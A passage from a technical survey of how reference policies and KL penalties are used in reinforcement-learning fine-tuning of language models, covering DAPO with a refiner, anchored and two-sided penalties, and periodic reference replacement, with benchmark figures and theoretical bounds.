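| HumanEval+ | 11.6 | 15.9 | 19.9 |
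| MBPP | 36.2 | 39.4 | 44.4 |
| MBPP+ | 40.2 | 43.9 | 46.8 |
| Average | 25.2 | 29.3 | 33.0 |

The refiner added 3.7 points to DAPO's average, a relative improvement of about 13 percent. The 30.8 percent improvement reported in the paper is relative to the untrained model. These benchmarks all test programming, so they don't measure changes in the model's other abilities.

The DAPO baseline may also be nonstandard. DAPO normally has no KL penalty, but the listed settings give it a KL coefficient of 0.01. If that penalty was active, the comparison is partly with a fixed reference, and removing the penalty might have narrowed the gap.

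The refiner's influence fades during training without needing a schedule. As the policy improves, it makes fewer mistakes that the frozen model can repair, and eventually the frozen model improves fewer than 10 percent of responses. Ma and colleagues report that even these occasional corrections remain useful. Removing the filter made training worse because a growing share of the refined responses were worse than the originals. Giving the corrections more weight sped up early learning but reduced variety and lowered the final reward.

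Generating a second response to every prompt increased training time by 48 percent, from 17.8 hours for DAPO alone to 26.3 hours. Both runs lasted 150 iterations, so the comparison doesn't show what DAPO would have achieved with the same computing time.

*Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) also intervenes only after errors, but it doesn't rewrite the response. It pulls the policy back toward the range of responses that are plausible under the reference, without matching their exact probabilities. This is meant to keep training from eliminating useful alternatives as it suppresses wrong answers and reinforces a few correct ones. The paper reports better first-attempt accuracy and a recovery in the number of problems solved over many attempts. Unlike the refiner, this method lets the starting model continue to influence which alternatives are kept.

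### Keeping part of the reference fixed

A penalty can also limit both speed and distance, as the two-sided penalty of He and colleagues does. If a quarter of the penalty is tied to the starting model and the rest to an average, the policy in the earlier example eventually stops at 400 units, instead of the 100 it reaches when the whole penalty is tied to the starting model.

He and colleagues also turn their objective into a supervised loss on the policy's own responses, called DAR. Each response gets a weight of

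(π_0(y) / π_t(y))^w · exp(A(y)/β)

where A is how much better than average the response is, and w is the share of the penalty tied to the starting model. The first factor reduces the weight of responses that have become much more common since training began. With w = 0.25, a response that is now 100 times as likely gets 32 percent of the weight it would otherwise have. With w = 0.1, it gets 63 percent.

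Their PPO experiments suggest that most of the benefit doesn't depend on clipping. Without clipping, the two-sided penalty still beat the initial model in 88.4 percent of comparisons, 2 points less than with clipping. In direct comparisons with standard PPO, the two versions won 58.5 and 60.4 percent of the time.

*Self-Evolve With a Reference* (2026) uses separate models as its fixed and moving references. Its method, AnchorLoop, trains one agent to create tasks and another to solve them with tools. At the start of each iteration, it saves a copy of the solver. The training signal compares the current solver with that copy on the same tasks, so the comparison stays relevant as the solver improves. The KL penalty still uses the frozen base model, so it discourages drift from that model throughout training. Munos and colleagues made a similar choice in the practical version of Nash-MD.

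### Replacing the reference when progress slows

Researchers also continued to use hard replacement in 2026, and offered new justifications for it. In *FABSVer*, Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters to solve a mathematics problem and judge their own solution in a single response. Late in training, the reward rose slowly and the KL divergence barely increased. They inferred that the fixed reference was limiting the policy, so they began copying the current policy into the reference at selected points. They report that this allowed the reward to keep growing.

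Their theoretical argument is that the average reward can't exceed

KL(π ‖ π_ref) + log E_ref[exp(r)]

where the second term is an average over the reference's responses. With a fixed reference, that term is constant, so the bound stops rising when the divergence does. The inequality is correct, but it's too loose to explain most plateaus. Rewards in *FABSVer* never exceed 1, and the second term is never negative, so the bound has no force once the divergence reaches 1 nat over a whole response. Long reasoning responses can pass that point while the divergence per token is still tiny. A plateau beyond it must have another cause, such as a penalty gradient that cancels what remains of the reward gradient.

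*Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) confirms the β/n rule for exact rounds and gives a more useful result for rounds that stop short of their optimum, comparing them with best-of-K sampling from the initial policy. The reward shortfall has two parts. The first depends on the initial reference and is β log K / T after T rounds. With β = 0.1 and K = 1,000, it is 0.69 after one round and 0.07 after ten. The second depends on how accurately each round fits its target, and more rounds don't remove it.

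That guarantee applies to a mixture that picks one of the T policies at random for each response. Developers normally release the last policy, which could be worse than the mixture if training deteriorates near the end. The paper gives a separate guarantee for the last policy, which requires right-or-wrong rewards and a limit on the total token-by-token mismatch during training.
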